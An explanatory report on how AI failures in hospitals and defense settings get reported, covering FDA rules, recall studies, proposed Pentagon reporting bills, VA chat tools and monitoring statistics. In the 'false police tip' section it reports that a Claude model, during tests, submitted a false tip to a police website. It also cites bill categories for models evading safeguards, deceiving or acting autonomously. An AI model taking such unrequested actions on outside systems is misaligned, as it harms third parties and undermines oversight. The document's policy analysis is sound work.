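A developer can stop a triage tool that misses sepsis only if somebody notices the problem and reports it. Medical device manufacturers have legal deadlines for such reports. The Pentagon's contractors have a deadline for reporting break-ins to their computers, but no general deadline for reporting a model that gives bad answers. Congress has been considering proposals that would partly fill that gap.

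### Who must tell the FDA, and how fast

The FDA's reporting rules, 21 CFR part 803, apply to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
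| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if no one has been hurt. Hospitals may report malfunctions but don't have to.

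To require a report, information only has to "reasonably suggest" that the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, and user error and poor labeling both count. A report isn't an admission of fault. The time limit for reporting starts when the hospital's medical staff learn of the event or, in most cases, when any employee of the manufacturer does.

If a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device that breaks FDA rules, the FDA treats this as a recall, even if the correction is only a software update. The agency puts the recall in class I if the device could well cause death or serious harm, class II if the harm would probably be temporary or serious harm is unlikely, and class III if any harm is unlikely. The manufacturer notifies its customers and checks that they have acted, and the FDA closes the recall when it is satisfied.

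A hospital whose nurses use a general chat account for triage is mostly outside the FDA's system for device reports and recalls. If a septic patient died after the model ranked them last, the hospital would investigate the death. But unless the FDA considered the model a device, its developer would have no 30-day deadline for reporting the death and no recall to announce.

### What the reports contain

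The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for AI devices that the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports. Nearly all the reports involved a handful of products, chiefly a blood glucose monitor and an instrument that identifies microbes.

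That pattern probably reflects who notices errors more than which devices are dangerous. Someone whose glucose reading looks wrong can prick a finger again and compare the two numbers, but a radiologist whose software fails to mark a tumour may never learn of the miss.

The study of benefit-risk reporting that found so few demographic details also counted failures among its 691 devices. Thirty-six devices had 489 adverse event reports between them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, mostly for software problems.

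A report about an AI device may also have little to do with its AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, and found too little information to decide about another 148. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events and traced 93 percent to the device and 7 percent to the way people used it. Most of the device problems involved input data, such as a poor image. But problems with how people used the device were about four times as likely to harm a patient, which is a reason to monitor its use as well as the model.

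In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the early months of use deserve the closest monitoring.

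None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody reports how many times each device worked. A device with no reports may be excellent, rarely used, or wrong in ways its users can't see.

### Why a wrong answer may never become a report

Suppose a triage product puts 92 percent of urgent patients in the top five places, as its manufacturer promised. An emergency department with four urgent patients a day sees 1,460 a year, so the product misses about 117 of them while meeting its specification. If the hospital's patients change and the rate falls to 85 percent, the product misses about 219, and the extra hundred or so look the same as the misses everyone expected.

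A nurse who sees one of these patients deteriorate will usually blame the infection, because the product hasn't crashed or shown an error message. A death is reportable if the ranking may have contributed, whether or not the product malfunctioned, but somebody has to suspect the ranking before they can report it.

Babic and colleagues argue that a reporting system designed around physical faults has no good category for a model that gets worse because its patients no longer resemble those in its training data, or because the link between symptoms and disease has changed. A better reporting form would help when staff already suspect the software, but to detect gradual decline, someone has to compare the device's answers with what happened to the patients.

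In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices after deployment. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, covered which measurements people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a response, and how users' behavior affects performance. The agency wanted methods already working in practice and proposed no new requirements. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

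Failures are hard to monitor in large part because the data are split. The manufacturer knows what its software calculated and the hospital knows which patients turned out to have sepsis, so neither can identify a missed case alone. The hospital may also hesitate to share records that could help a patient sue it.

### What defense contractors must report now

Under the Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause, contractors have 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident that affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Separate military rules require investigations of accidents that injure people or damage equipment.

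If a staff's software ranks an ambush warning too low among intelligence reports, the error may fall under neither rule. No intruder caused it, and investigators of the ambush might never check how the reports were ranked. The law firm Wiley noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

### The Senate's proposed deadlines

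Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations, which would set three deadlines:

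- 72 hours after discovery for national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights
- seven days for weaknesses in a model or worrying behavior, counted from when the company discovers that the issue is material
- at least every 90 days, a certification that the information already given to the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

That information would include the companies' security practices, who can access their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. This is much more than most buyers learn from documents supplied before purchase, and it would keep coming after the sale.

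The $100 million threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it's a poor measure of danger. It would exempt a $5 million contract for a tool that proposes targets but cover a $150 million contract for AI office assistants.

Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill with the same reporting deadlines, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It has no dollar threshold and covers companies that supply models the defense secretary designates as frontier models. Companies would have 72 hours to report incidents such as theft, poisoned training data, and unauthorised changes to system prompts or safety filters. They would have seven days to report others, such as deception and unauthorised autonomous action. Reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the defense secretary would then pass them to the contracting officer,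 the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command, among others. The Armed Services Committees would receive notice within another seven days.

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a milder proposal in the House. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on disloyal insiders but would not require any reporting.

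### The House's incident program

The House's defense bill would set up a program for the whole department rather than impose a duty on a few large suppliers. Section 1501 of the May subcommittee draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would put one official in charge of collecting reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

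Incidents would include cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or makes a mission noticeably less effective. They would also include near misses, events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The buried ambush warning would therefore count even if a patrol happened to take another road.

The official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, from the program that runs the system, or across the department. In the most serious cases, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. Congress would get an annual report from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents and the main trends.

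The draft calls for "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline. That could work in an office that wants to know about its mistakes, but an office that doesn't can wait three months and still describe its report as prompt. Wiley also found it unclear who would have to report.

People who report in good faith would have some protection from retaliation, because the Pentagon couldn't punish them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley thinks this may give contractors less security than they hope. The firm also worries that contractors will hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. That concern is fair for early prototypes but much weaker for a model already ranking reports for a commander.

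Neither the Senate bill nor the House program was law by early December. The program seems to have survived in the version of the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill that the House passed in July, since the official record of that version refers to section 2224b of title 10, the number the program would take. The House and Senate were still reconciling their texts on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Banks has also spoken of reporting duties for AI contractors as part of the defense bill, in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, so some of the Senate's language could still become law as part of it.

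### The false police tip

In July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites during its tests and internal work. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

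The case tests the deadlines well because it was strange, fairly harmless and slow to come to light.

| Rule | Would the tip start the clock? | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | No, because the model was not a device and caused no injury | Nobody |
| Current Pentagon cyber clause | No, because the tip involved no defense information | Nobody |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill, 72 hours | Probably not, because nobody stole or sabotaged anything | Nobody |
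| Banks and Gillibrand bill, seven days | Perhaps, once Anthropic discovered that the issue was material | The Pentagon |
| Gillibrand's earlier bill, seven days | Perhaps, once Anthropic discovered behavior that a reasonable person would think likely to be material | Several Pentagon offices, then Congress |
| House incident program | Probably not, because the model was not working for the department | Nobody |

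It is unclear whether Anthropic would have been covered. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but by July the department was phasing Claude out. The earlier bill would also apply only if the secretary had designated the company's models, and officials might not think to designate a small model like Haiku 4.5.

Small differences in wording could move the deadline by weeks. Suppose the model sent the tip on 15 July, an employee found it on 15 September, and the company concluded on 1 October that it belonged to a material pattern. Under the newer bill, the report would be due on 8 October, one day before Anthropic published. Under the earlier bill, if a reasonable person would have seen the problem at once, the report would be due on 22 September and Congress would know by 29 September.

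One false tip in a spam folder may not look material. Several unwanted actions on government websites do, but a company sees the pattern only after it has investigated the individual cases. It therefore makes sense to count the reporting deadline from the first odd event and allow a short, incomplete report. The Pentagon's understaffed AI office would then receive many trivial reports and struggle to read them. A reasonable compromise might be a monthly list of minor events, with a quick report for anything that reached an outside system.

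In this example, neither version would have helped during the two months before anyone knew about the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a careless company a small reason not to look. For tests with live internet access, a better rule would require the developer to log every action on an outside website and review the log within a week. The developer would then probably have found the tip in July.

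None of the rules would have required anyone to tell the Philadelphia police, either. The Pentagon bills understandably protect the Pentagon, but it was a police detective who might have wasted an afternoon on a false lead. A buyer should ask for a contract term requiring the developer to warn anyone its model has affected, as well as the customer.

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the largest health systems in the United States, has the same problem as the hospital in the example. The department's inspector general reported in a memorandum of 15 January 2026 that the health system had authorised two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patient information. Clinicians could paste in details from a patient's record and use the answers in their notes and decisions.

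The inspector general found no formal process to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. The officials in charge of AI worked together informally and did not coordinate with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when they authorised the tools. Without a formal process, nobody could spot patterns in the mistakes or pass the lessons on to users. The review was still under way, so the memorandum contained no recommendations.

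It described a potential danger to patients rather than counting injuries. Even a low count would have given little reassurance, because the health system had no process for finding injuries.

The department already had people who collect and study reports of medical mistakes, and military and veterans' hospitals share a system for these reports, Joint Patient Safety Reporting. The hospital in the example could add a question to its incident form asking whether an AI tool might have played a part and, if so, which one. This would cost almost nothing and would give the safety office a reason to learn which tools the wards are using, which the director may not know.

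A White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-21, also gave federal agencies a year to start monitoring AI that it classes as high-impact, including many medical uses, and to stop using tools that don't comply. Agencies can easily miss a chat account under such a rule, because it becomes high-impact only when, say, a nurse types a medical question.

### What the hospital should log, sample and review

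The hospital and the commander's staff already need a record of each input, output, model version and human response. To monitor the system, they should also record failed requests, blocked answers and, most importantly, what happened afterwards. Because the hospital's logs contain medical records, it should restrict access to them and decide in advance how long to keep them.

For the triage tool, a clinician can review every patient who turned out to be urgent, about 120 a month. The review has to include patients the hospital sent home who came back sicker, or it will overlook some of the worst mistakes. If the tool still puts 92 percent of urgent patients in the top five places, it will miss about 10 a month on average.

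The hospital could investigate whenever the month's count reaches 15. A tool that hadn't changed would trigger an investigation in about 6 percent of months. One that had slipped to 85 percent would trigger one in 81 percent of months, so the hospital would probably find out within a month or two. A slip to 89 percent would trigger one in only 34 percent of months. To catch small declines like that, the staff should also look at the total over several months.

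If a patient dies or nearly dies after a low ranking, someone should review the case that day instead of waiting for the monthly count, and decide whether the nurses should stop using the tool.

Each month, a doctor could compare 60 randomly chosen pages of the summaries with the full records, which would take five hours at five minutes a page. If none of the 60 contained a serious omission, the true rate could still be nearly 5 percent. Five months in a row without one would lower that upper limit to about 1 percent. The count has to start again when the model changes.

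Random checks work badly for the intelligence ranking. The officers read the top 50 of 500 reports, so a checker could read a random 10 of the other 450 each day. If those 450 included one real warning every day for a month, the checker would have only about a 49 percent chance of finding any of the 30. It would be more efficient for staff to search the previous days' reports for warnings after each attack and see where the model ranked them. They should do the same after a near miss, so that they don't have to wait for casualties to find the model's mistakes.

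### What only the vendor can see

Some failures are too rare for one buyer to recognise. If a fault affects one visit in 10,000, a hospital with 80 visits a day will see it about once every four months and will probably attribute it to chance. Across 200 such hospitals using the same model, there would be one or two cases a day. Only the developer can connect them, and only if the hospitals report their cases and someone at the developer reads the reports.

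The developer also knows about faulty servers, stolen weights, and odd model behavior in its own tests, such as the police tip. The hospital can't discover these by studying its own patients or keeping careful logs.

Privacy makes this harder, because a developer can't find failures in requests that a hospital forbids it to keep. The Pentagon has gone further with Claude Gov, whose prompts Anthropic can't see. That may well be right for secret intelligence, but it means only the commander's staff can notice a bad ranking. They would have to describe the failure to the developer without revealing the reports, perhaps by inventing an example that produces the same mistake.

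The hospital can ask for a similar exchange in its contract. It would send the developer a short account of each serious error, with the patient's identity removed. In return, the developer would tell the hospital about any fault that could affect triage, within seven days of an employee first learning of it, or within one day if patients might already be in danger.
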